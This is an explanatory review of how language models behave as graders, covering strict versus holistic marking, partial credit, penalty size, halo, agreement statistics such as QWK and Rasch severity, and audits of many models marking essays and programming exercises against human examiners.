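# Strict and holistic marking by language models: partial credit, size of penalties and agreement with human graders

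## What strict and holistic marking mean, and how they are measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now mark student essays, exam answers, mathematical proofs and the output of other language models, mostly because human marking is expensive. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* that marking one long exam in a large course takes hundreds of hours and that qualified graders are scarce. Graders, whether people or models, differ in how high they mark, how much credit they give for half an answer, and how many marks they take off for the same mistake. People tend to describe these habits loosely as strict or holistic. A strict grader takes off marks, often many, for every departure from the expected answer, while a holistic grader judges the answer as a whole and forgives local faults.

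### How an answer gets its mark

Examiners usually check a student's work against a reference answer, or model solution. They often also have a marking scheme, which lists the steps or points that earn marks and how many marks each is worth. A ten-mark physics problem might have two marks for the diagram, five for the method and three for the result. Essays have no single right answer, so examiners mark them with a rubric, a scoring guide that describes what work at each level looks like.

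A holistic rubric uses one scale to give an overall mark. An analytic rubric has a separate scale for each criterion, and the total is usually the sum. The essay paper in ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, has an analytic rubric with five competencies, each marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models mark ENEM essays on that rubric. Most of the models also gave 125 of the essays a single mark out of 1,000, which helps to separate the effect of the rubric's structure from that of the essays.

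When the grader is a language model, all this material goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Habibullah and colleagues used this method to mark a university computer-vision exam in Saudi Arabia. For each student and each question, the model received the question, the rubric, the reference solution, some general guidelines, a breakdown of every item that could earn marks, and the student's code notebook. It returned a score, any bonus marks and a written rationale. Prompts were up to 22,000 characters long, and half to two thirds of each was reference material that was the same for every student. The code was never run, so a model that deducted marks for a program that "does not run" was judging only from reading it. The exam's neutral instruction, the baseline for comparing other wordings, began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", which suggests that readers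 can infer little from the word "strict" alone.

Sunkavalli asked for scores in a short fixed format and changed any score the scale didn't allow to the nearest one it did. If a score fell midway between two allowed values, Sunkavalli rounded it down, so a 100 on an ENEM competency became an 80.

Holistic marking is a way of grading that doesn't depend on the rubric's format. A grader with a holistic rubric can still look for errors and drop a level for each one, while a grader with an analytic rubric can form a single opinion of an essay and give much the same score on all five criteria. Psychologists call this second habit halo, meaning that an overall impression influences sub-scores that should be separate. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), adds that the impression may come from a single feature that the rater considers very important. Halo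 can therefore lower marks as easily as raise them.

Researchers studied halo in people long before language models existed. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) trace it to Edward Thorndike's research of 1920. They reviewed more than 20 articles from the 1970s and found four ways of measuring it. The simplest is to correlate the sub-scores with one another and treat a high correlation as halo. But good writers tend to be good at several things, so some of the correlation reflects real ability. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for ability.

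### Severity, partial credit and penalty size

To call a grader strict is to run together several properties that can vary separately.

Severity is a systematic tendency to mark below a stated human standard, and leniency is the opposite. Both words date from rating research around 1930, when examiners already knew the problem well. According to Chance's *The Grabovsky Curve*, an article in a statistics magazine, a common finding early in the 20th century was that different raters' marks for one essay varied about as much as one rater's marks for different examinees. Ninety years later the psychometrician Darrell Bock found the same in a Californian exam for teachers. Sunkavalli found that language models also differ widely in severity.

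The definition refers to a "stated human standard" because whether a rater looks severe depends on what their marks are compared with. Saal and colleagues report that by far the most common test of severity compared a rater's average mark with the midpoint of the scale. On that test, even an accurate rater looks lenient when marking a strong class. Comparing the rater's marks with human marks for the same work avoids this problem, but the result is only as good as those human marks.

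Partial credit is a mark between zero and full marks, given to an answer that is incomplete or partly wrong. A grader who rarely gives it tends to award full marks to nearly right answers and zero to half-right ones.

Penalty size is the number of marks a grader takes off for a given error or departure. Suppose a student draws the right diagram for the physics problem and follows the right method, but drops a minus sign in the last line. One examiner takes off a single mark, another withholds all three marks for the result, and a very harsh one gives zero because the answer is wrong. In that last case, a very large penalty has the same effect as refusing partial credit. The two differ when a student writes half a solution without a mistake and runs out of time, because there is no error to penalise and the mark depends entirely on what the grader gives for unfinished work.

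A grader's severity can be measured by its average mark over many answers, and its use of partial credit by the marks it gives to answers that humans placed mid-scale. Penalty size is the hardest to measure from ordinary exam scripts, because two real answers seldom differ by one error and nothing else. The cleanest method is to plant an error in a copy of an answer, have the grader mark both versions, and take the difference between the two marks.

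### Four answers, three graders

Suppose human graders score four answers 9, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, and three other graders mark the same answers. The pass mark is 6.

| | Marks | Correlation | Bias | MAE | QWK | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 9, 7, 4, 2 | | | | | first and second |
| Grader A | 7, 5, 2, 0 | 1.00 | −2 | 2 | 0.78 | first only |
| Grader B | 10, 8, 5, 3 | 1.00 | +1 | 1 | 0.94 | first and second |
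| Grader C | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.93 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 | first and second |

Bias is the average of the grader's mark minus the human mark. A negative bias means the grader is stricter than the humans. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the same differences without their signs. Grader C's differences on four answers are +1, +3, −4 and −2. They sum to −2, so the bias is −0.5. Without their signs they sum to 10, so the MAE is 2.5.

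Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together along a straight line. Adding the same amount to every mark in one set leaves it unchanged, so A and B both have a correlation of 1 even though their marks differ by three on every answer. The second student, whom the humans gave a 7, fails under A. Readers therefore cannot judge severity from a study that reports only correlations.

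Grader C has a different fault. It marks strong answers generously and weak ones harshly, and these errors nearly cancel, so its bias is only −0.5. It gives the third student 0 for an answer that the humans thought worth 4. At a pass mark of 6, C passes exactly the students whom the humans pass, even though it has the largest MAE in the table. At a pass mark of 4, the third student would fail under C and pass under the humans.

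Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is, with correlation, the usual headline figure in research on automated essay scoring. It compares the squared disagreements between two graders with the disagreements one would expect from chance, that is, if someone shuffled each grader's marks among the answers at random:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

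A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Because of the squaring, a disagreement of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. For A the two averages are 4 and 18.5, which gives 0.78. For C they are 7.5 and 32.5, which gives 0.77. QWK therefore reflects A's severity, which correlation does not, but it rates A and C almost equally even though C's squared errors are nearly twice as large. This is because C's marks are so extreme that chance alone would produce large disagreements, and the formula discounts C's errors accordingly. The correction for chance has a further weakness with machines because it allows for random agreement, and *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that machine errors tend to be systematic.

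Scale compression, the opposite of C's fault, means marking weak work too high and strong work too low. A grader who gave the four answers 7, 6, 5 and 4 would have a bias of zero, a correlation above 0.99 and an MAE of 1.5. Marks can also bunch somewhere other than the middle of the scale, so Saal and colleagues use "central tendency" only for bunching at the midpoint and "restriction of range" for bunching anywhere.

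Some of these faults are much easier to correct than others. With an anchor set, a sample of work that humans have already marked, anyone can see that A marks two points too low and B one point too high, and can shift their marks to match. Adjusting a grader's marks to the human scale in this way is called calibration (in machine learning, the word often refers instead to the accuracy of a model's stated confidence). Shifting or stretching C's marks can't correct them, because the 9 and the 7 have both become 10 and can no longer be told apart.

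### The human floor

Human graders also disagree with each other, so an MAE is hard to interpret without the human floor, which is the average difference between two human graders' marks for the same work. In the Saudi computer-vision exam, two people independently marked each of 570 students, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. On a machine-learning exam at the same university, with 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points, the floor was 5.13 points.

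An MAE below the floor does not by itself show that a model marks better than a person. Habibullah and colleagues warn that the comparison favours the model. The floor is calculated by comparing one human's marks with another's, so it includes both people's errors in full. The model's MAE is calculated against the average of the two humans' marks, and averaging cancels part of their errors.

A rough estimate of the advantage assumes that each human's marks contain independent, roughly bell-shaped random errors with a standard deviation of s, and that no human is more severe than another. The gap between two humans' marks then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The gap between a third human's marks and the average of the first two has a standard deviation of √1.5 × s, or about 1.22s. The third human's MAE would therefore be 13% below the floor, even though that human is no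 better than the other two. On the computer-vision exam, where the floor is 2.61, that means an MAE of about 2.26.

A fairer test compares the model with each human separately. For every student, Habibullah and colleagues compute

d = ½ × (|M − H1| + |M − H2|) − |H1 − H2|

where M is the model's mark and H1 and H2 are the two human marks. If d averages below zero, the model disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the neutral instruction, had an MAE of 2.43, comfortably under the floor. Its average d was +0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.41, so it was statistically level with a human grader and if anything slightly worse. With an instruction to be lenient its MAE was 2.25 and its d was −0.01, almost exactly where the rough arithmetic puts a grader as good as a human. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with an MAE of 1.64 and a d of −0.54, passed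 the test outright.

Even then, "better" means more reliable, since the two humans are the only standard available. The floor also varies between pairs of graders. Ten fixed pairs marked the computer-vision exam, and the average disagreement within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks.

Another way round the problem is to estimate the error in the human marks and allow for it. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a measure of this kind alongside QWK, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

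PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

T is the student's true score, roughly the average that the student would get from infinitely many human graders. Researchers cannot observe T, so to estimate how far human marks differ from it, they need more than one human mark for at least some of the work. Many datasets have only one mark per piece of work.

### Separating severity from the quality of the work

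Two humans may also agree because they share a fault. Eckes's chapter for the Council of Europe analyses 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language, which 18 trained specialists marked on a four-level scale. Raters 13 and 16, the two most severe, gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, one of the highest rates of agreement of any pair. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 5 of 21 essays, and Rater 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements, yet their marks had a respectable correlation of 0.66.

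Each rater in such an exam sees different essays, so a low average may come from a severe rater or from weak essays. Eckes separates the two with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. It builds on an older model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch for questions with right and wrong answers. As Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* lays it out, Rasch's original has two terms: the logarithm of the odds that a person succeeds on an item equals the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Linacre's extension adds the grader, and it deals with a scale of marks one step at a time:

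log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = Q − S − C − T(k)

P(k) is the probability that a particular grader awards a piece of work the mark k on a particular criterion, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next mark down. Q is the quality of the work, S the severity of the grader, C the difficulty of the criterion, and T(k) the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. The log-odds of the grader awarding k rather than k − 1 equal the quality of the work minus the grader's severity, the criterion's difficulty and the step's difficulty.

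Severity is measured in logits. If the other terms cancel out, a grader with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring marks. A grader with a severity of 1 who gives one of those two marks chooses the higher one 27% of the time. The raters of German essays ranged in severity from −2.24 to +2.40 logits, so the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring levels were about a hundred times better with the most lenient rater than with the most severe. With the levels numbered 2 to 5, the most severe rater's average was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23, after adjustment for the essays each had marked. All the raters had been trained extensively.

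The same equation works for language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to 17 models' ratings of news article summaries. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted it to nine models' ratings of how hateful social media comments were.

The equation fixes only differences, so adding 1 to the quality of every piece of work and 1 to the severity of every grader leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point for severity. Eckes put it at the average rater, which is reasonable for a panel of people. With a panel of models, the same choice would show which models are harsher than the others, but not whether the whole panel is harsh. Measuring severity against a human standard requires anchoring the scale to human ratings, as Sachdeva and Boudol did in one of their analyses.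 They held the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values that human ratings had produced, and estimated the models' severities against those.

A single severity term also cannot describe Grader C, who is generous to good work and harsh on weak work. If the analyst estimates T(k) separately for each grader, C's steps come out in the wrong order, with getting above zero harder than getting from the middle score to the top. Steps can be disordered even where graders agree. Sachdeva and Boudol found no sensible order in the steps for their items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, although the nine models agreed well with one another on most items (0.758 for violence on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Severity may also vary with the kind of work or the group of students. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003)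 treats this "differential" severity as a separate effect.

A residual is the gap between the mark a grader gave and the mark the equation predicts from the quality, severity, criterion and steps. Cong and colleagues compared residuals for people and models across 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, and the sizes of their residuals at only 0.15. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. But when only the larger models and the expert human raters were compared, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while that for residuals was only 0.09. The summaries on which the models' ratings were furthest from prediction were mostly not the ones on which people's were, and correcting for severity would not have removed this disagreement.

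## Audits in which many models mark the same work

Exam boards need Rasch models to tell severe examiners from weak scripts because they can seldom pay every examiner to read every script. Language models are cheap enough for all of them to mark everything, and then subtraction will do. In this kind of design, which statisticians call crossed, each mark is a sum:

X = μ + E + M + EM + R

Here μ is the average of all the marks, E is how much better or worse the essay is than the average essay, and M is how far the model marks above or below the other models. EM is the further amount this model adds or subtracts on this particular essay, and R is the variation from one run to the next. Every model marks the same essays, so the average of E is the same for all of them, while EM and R average almost zero over many essays. The gap between two models' averages is therefore the gap between their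 values of M. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates a judge's bias this way, as the judge's mean minus the panel's mean.

M only compares a model with the rest of the panel, so an auditor still needs human marks for the same work to call a model strict. M also includes the effect of anything that stays fixed during the audit, such as the wording of the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses artificial data, adds terms for the severity of each wording and for wordings that make one model stricter but not another. An audit with only one wording can't show whether a model is strict in general or only with that wording.

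### Twelve models on Portuguese and English essays

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 is the most thorough of these studies. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian exam, on its five competencies. The essays covered eight topics and the whole range of human marks. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four sets in ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 competition. Each model marked each essay at least three times, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). The audit limited replies to 100 tokens, a few dozen words, so the models had no room to reason about an essay before marking it. Including side experiments, the audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

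Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. The protocol was posted publicly only after collection, so the evidence for that order comes from Sunkavalli's own records.

| Model | Bias, Portuguese essays (points of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks, Portuguese | Average bias, English essays (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
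| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
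| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

The most lenient and strictest models were 219 points apart on the Portuguese essays (95% interval 212 to 226). That is about 44 points on each of the five competencies, more than one full step on ENEM's scale. The correlations hardly vary. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would pick Opus 4.6, which marked the average essay 147 points below the humans, over Nova 2 Lite, which marked it 23 points below. QWK ranged from .18 to .38 and is affected by severity, but a reader can't tell from a QWK of .30 whether a grader is 30 points too high or 190 too low.

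The correlations are probably so low partly because the human marks are noisy. Two trained people marked every English essay. The best model on each set of essays correlated with one of them at .51 to .69, while the two people correlated with each other at .62 to .77.

All eleven models marked lower than the humans on all four English sets. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the set, while the two human markers' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0%. The range of eleven graders will nearly always be wider than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' were 8 to 15 times as large, though the human figure for each set comes from just two markers. In Eckes's study, described in the previous section, the strictest and most lenient of 18 trained raters of German essays were 1.23 levels apart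 on a scale whose ends are three levels apart. That gap is 41% of the range, more than the models' spread on any of the English sets. The models differed in severity much more than the ASAP markers did, but not obviously more than trained human raters can.

### How much of the variation is severity

Sunkavalli divided the variance of the Portuguese marks among its sources. The square root of each variance is a standard deviation in points, which is easier to picture.

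| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | 117 |
| Model (severity) | 16.7% | 64 |
| Model by essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeat run | 7.8% | 43 |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Model by topic | 1.0% | 16 |

Differences in severity between the models are the largest source of variation in the marks after the essays themselves. Each source's share of the variation depends on how Sunkavalli sampled the essays. A sample that wasn't balanced across the range of human marks would probably give the essays a larger share and the models a smaller one.

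The model-by-essay term is almost as large as severity, and correcting a model's average does not reduce it. After that correction, the gap between two models' marks for the same essay would still have a standard deviation of about 83 points (√2 × 59), before counting variation between runs. The model-by-topic term is tiny, so a model that was strict on one of the eight topics was about equally strict on the other seven.

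Randomness also had little effect on how severely the models marked. When Sunkavalli set the temperature to 0, the average mark moved by no more than 9 points for any of the eleven models tested, although the temperature setting had caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs. A model can therefore give the same mark every time and still be 189 points too low on average.

Repeat runs measure a model's consistency only if the model runs again each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service carrying the requests had answered 99.8% of the repeats with a stored copy of the first reply, which made every judge look perfectly consistent. Sunkavalli's repeats varied, so copying on that scale can't have happened there.

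### New versions of the same model

The panel included five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer model from the same company. To test whether the shifts between them could be due to chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences at random and recorded the largest average shift among the pairs each time. All five real shifts were larger than at least 99% of these recorded values. The table lists the real shifts alongside the change in average bias on the English essays, calculated from the first table.

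| Change of version | Portuguese essays (% of range) | English essays (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +4.5 | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 |

Model updates did not consistently make marking stricter or more lenient. Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points stricter with the next. Only the change from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite had a large effect of similar size in both languages. The biggest shift, from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, reversed in English, where the newer model was slightly more lenient on average.

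QWK changed measurably in four of the five pairs of model versions, falling by about .11 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and rising by about .15 between the two Nova models. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that new versions would change severity but leave QWK within .02 of its old value, so that anyone tracking only agreement would miss the change.

Sunkavalli also had the models mark the same twelve essays at the start, middle and end of the study to detect unannounced changes to the models. These checks showed that the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English runs.

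### Halo, and a comparison that reversed

Halo is the pull of one overall impression on all the sub-scores, so it bears on whether models mark holistically. Sunkavalli measured it as the average correlation between a grader's Rasch residuals on different criteria. The models averaged .264 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from .15 for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite. Human graders averaged .148, but on two of the English sets. The gap of .116 was just over the pre-registered threshold of .10 for calling the models worse.

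The comparison had a weakness, because the models' figure came from five Portuguese competencies and the humans' from different criteria on English essays. Sunkavalli therefore had the models mark the same two English sets on the humans' criteria, and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's marks. This reversed the result. The models' median halo was .19 on the first set, against .36 and .47 for the two humans, and .37 on the second, against .53 and .59. No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set.

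The figures for the human graders rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, although their marks hadn't changed, because the second Rasch model included the language models. A statistic that depends this much on the comparison group is weak evidence. Sunkavalli ordered the second test only after seeing the first result, and treats the question as open. Asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect in the cheaper models, which suggests that some of it comes from producing all five marks in one reply.

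Halo may be linked to leniency. The four models with the most halo on the Portuguese essays (Nova 2 Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Nova Pro) were all in the more lenient half of the panel. But Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.5 were also in that half and had some of the least halo, and twelve models are too few to show that holistic graders are lenient.

### Eighteen models on programming exercises

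Essays have no correct answer, so a model's low average could reflect taste. Programming exercises have firmer standards. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) tested 18 models on 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course for cognitive science students in Poznań. Each model was prompted to solve the problem itself, compare its solution with the student's, and label the student's work correct (1), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The printed prompt doesn't define "almost correct", so the standard for earning the half mark was left to each model.

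The teachers' average mark was 0.726, higher than any model's. They gave full marks to 63% of the answers and, judging by their average, split the rest about equally between half marks and zeros. The table shows the teachers and ten of the models.

| Grader | Zero | Half mark | Full mark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 18% | 18% | 63% | 0.726 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.608 |
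| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 51% | 26% | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 42% | 0.511 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 34% | 31% | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32% | 45% | 23% | 0.454 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47% | 23% | 30% | 0.418 |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 22% | 30% | 0.414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 22% | 29% | 0.399 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59% | 13% | 28% | 0.346 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69% | 4% | 27% | 0.290 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are about equally severe, with practically the same average mark, but GPT-4o mini gave half marks to half of all the answers and GPT-4o to about one in six. A student would therefore usually prefer GPT-4o mini for a partly working program and GPT-4o for a perfect one.

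The strictest models had low averages because they gave few half marks. GPT-4.1 nano, at the bottom of the table, gave full marks slightly more often than GPT-4o mini did, but it almost never gave a half mark, so nearly everything else got zero. The two DeepSeek models show the same pattern. DeepSeek Reasoner gave more full marks than DeepSeek Chat, but its average was lower because it gave so many more zeros. On a three-point scale, a low average may reflect how rarely a model gives partial credit more than a high standard for full marks.

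Agreement with the teachers was poor. Jukiewicz measured it with an intraclass correlation, a statistic that, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one grader marks consistently lower than another. It ranged from .20 for GPT-4.1 nano to .47 for Haiku 3.5. When Jukiewicz replaced the teachers' marks with the most common mark among the 18 models, most of the figures rose above .80. This comparison slightly inflates agreement, since each model's own marks helped determine the most common mark. The teachers may have been tired or generous, as Jukiewicz suggests, or the models may share a fault, such as giving zero to work that a teacher would give some credit. Someone would have to check the disputed programs to find out which explanation is right.

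Jukiewicz also grouped the models by how closely their marks rose and fell together, and the groups mostly matched the companies that made the models. Anand found a similar pattern among five open-weight judges, which disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them once differences in their use of the scale had been removed. This similarity is in which answers the models mark higher, and it is a poor guide to how severely they mark. The DeepSeek pair shows this, as do GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from three companies but had averages too close to tell apart. Jukiewicz's written descriptions of the groups are unreliable on severity. They describe GPT-5 as giving very few zeros, but the paper's own count is 2,893.

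### Whether one number describes a model's severity

Ranking graders doesn't require a Rasch model when the data are complete. Sunkavalli also fitted one, and it put the twelve language models in exactly the same order as their plain averages did. The Rasch model is useful here for testing whether a single severity figure is enough for each grader.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine main models rate social media comments for hatefulness. In their study, a "severe" rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they judged the comments more harshly, but a model's severity often varied with what it was asked. When they let each model's severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from the model's overall severity. Every model was readier to call a comment hate speech than its overall severity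 predicted, and most were less ready to agree that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence. In a separate test on 5,990 comments, severity also depended on which group a comment was about in 82 of 126 combinations.

A model's maker was a poor predictor of its severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored −0.18 logits and its open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored −0.76, so GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across 33 models, severity scores rose with a general index of capability (a correlation of 0.52), so stronger models tended to flag less and to be closer to people in severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, severity changed significantly only for the four of the nine main models that were lowest on the index.

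Cong and colleagues, whose 17 small models rated news summaries, also tried giving each rater a separate severity on each criterion. The sizes of people's and models' residuals still correlated at only 0.28, so most of the mismatch isn't explained by raters being consistently harsher on some criteria than on others. In the main analysis, which didn't include these separate severities, the mismatch was greatest for factual consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article. By the study's measure, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard cases for the models and 51% were for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for the people.

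### A trait of the model or of the pairing

Calling Sonnet 4.6 "strict" implies that another researcher, using different essays and a different prompt, would also find it strict. Several features of Sunkavalli's audit make that doubtful, some more than others.

All the calls went through one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and other platforms can run the same model on different hardware or at lower numerical precision. Anand tested the effect of changing provider by including one judge twice, through two providers, in a panel of nine that scored the answers of 42 AI systems. The change of provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as a change of model. But Anand measured disagreement about which systems were better, so a provider that lowered every mark by the same amount would not have affected the result. The access route can also affect whether a model gives a rating at all. In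 Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused to rate 5 of 70 comments when they reached it directly and none when they went through an intermediary.

The human marks for the Portuguese essays are a weaker point. They came from websites where students send in practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli checked that the order of the models and the 219-point spread stay the same when severity is measured from the panel's own average, but the zero point, which separates lenient models from strict ones, depends on the human marks. If the websites' markers were 60 points more generous than ENEM's official examiners, four more models would count as lenient, and Llama 3.3 70B would be 90 points too high instead of 30. The rule for marks that the scale didn't allow may also have moved some models, since rounding a 100 down to 80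 makes a model that tends to give round numbers look stricter.

Wording and format raise the most serious doubts. Sunkavalli had the rubric reworded in each language without changing its content, then compared how eleven models ranked by severity under the two versions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was .89 in Portuguese, meaning that about 3 of the 55 pairs of models changed places. In English it was .56, or about 12 pairs, which failed the pre-registered standard of .8. The English spread was steadier than the order, falling only from 33% to 26% of the range on the set tested. A deliberate change of tone can have a much larger effect. On the Saudi computer-vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that changing the instruction from neutral to strict moved the average bias of one model, GLM-4-32B, from +0.50 to −9.43 marks out of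 35.

The rubric's format affected severity even when the essays and language stayed the same. When Sunkavalli asked for a single mark out of 1,000 instead of five sub-scores, severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks (roughly 140 points) in one direction and 0.41 (roughly 75 points) in the other, depending on the model. These shifts are a large part of the whole 219-point spread.

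The models' order of strictness changed more between languages. Kendall's tau between the Portuguese and English results, calculated from the first table, is only about .31, with 19 of the 55 pairs of models changing places. The two models at the extremes in Portuguese, Llama 3.3 70B and Sonnet 4.6, were fifth and sixth strictest of the eleven in English, less than one percentage point apart. Language is only one possible cause, because the two collections also differ in rubric, scale, type of essay and human markers.

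Sunkavalli's English results consist of 44 biases, one for each of eleven models on each of four essay sets. Dividing their variance in the same way as before gives 72% to the essay set, 14% to the model and 14% to the combination of the two. How far a model falls below the human marks therefore depends mostly on the task and on the people who set its standard. But about half of the variance between models persisted from one set to the next. Most of that comes from two models, Haiku 4.5 at the strict end and Nova 2 Lite at the lenient end, and both were on the same side of the panel in Portuguese. "Strict" and "lenient" come close to describing those two models in general, at least for essays and compared with the other models tested. For most of the others, the words describe a version of the model working with a particular rubric, wording and kind of essay.

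## Comparisons with examiners' marks on real essays

Almost every model in Sunkavalli's audit marked lower than the humans, but the main set of human marks came from practice websites. Other researchers have compared models' marks with those that examiners gave in school tests and degree courses. Some found the models harsher than the examiners, and others found them more generous. Nearly all also found scale compression, in which models mark weak essays too high and strong essays too low, so the models' main tendency may be to avoid very high and very low marks rather than to mark strictly.

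### The first results on school essays

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 gave lower marks than human raters on two sets of American school essays from the ASAP collection. On 1,783 essays about the usefulness of computers, marked from 1 to 6, the two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27, while Llama 2 averaged 3.62 and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.90. On 1,569 pieces about patience, the humans averaged about 8 and gave at most 12, while Llama 2 averaged 2.66 and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.07. GPT-3.5's marks for the computer essays also correlated weakly with the humans' marks, at just over 0.2 compared with 0.72 between the two humans, so raising them all by the same amount would not have made them useful.

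In a larger study from the same university, *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave three GPT models and three generations of Llama the same two sets of essays, plus 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English. Agreement with human raters on the school essays was still poor, with a QWK of at most 0.30, compared with 0.72 between the humans. Most of the models again marked the patience essays low, but Llama 2 tended to mark the English learners' essays higher than the human raters did.

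Llama 2 was also much less harsh on the patience essays than in the 2024 study. Its mean absolute error was 21% of the scale, or about 2.5 marks. In the 2024 study, its average was 5.4 marks below the humans', so its mean absolute error must have been at least 5.4. The essays were the same and the model was nominally the same, but the prompts were different, so their wording is a likely cause.

### Undergraduate essays in Britain

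OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, covers 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities submitted for their degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every essay on the British scale of 0 to 100, where 70 earns a first, 60 an upper second, 50 a lower second and 40 a third. The team tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays and kept the one with the lowest error for each model. All three chosen prompts listed how often examiners gave each grade, and those for Claude and Gemini included no rubric.

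The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. The last column is a rough estimate of how far off, on average, a grader would be if they gave every essay the university's average mark. It assumes the human marks follow a bell curve, in which case their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations.

| University | Human average (standard deviation) | Same degree class | Rank correlation | Average gap (marks) | Gap if every essay got the average mark |
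|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 68.0 (8.6) | 63% | 0.65 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Nottingham | 62.6 (6.8) | 53% | 0.50 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 62.5 (11.2) | 35% | 0.36 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
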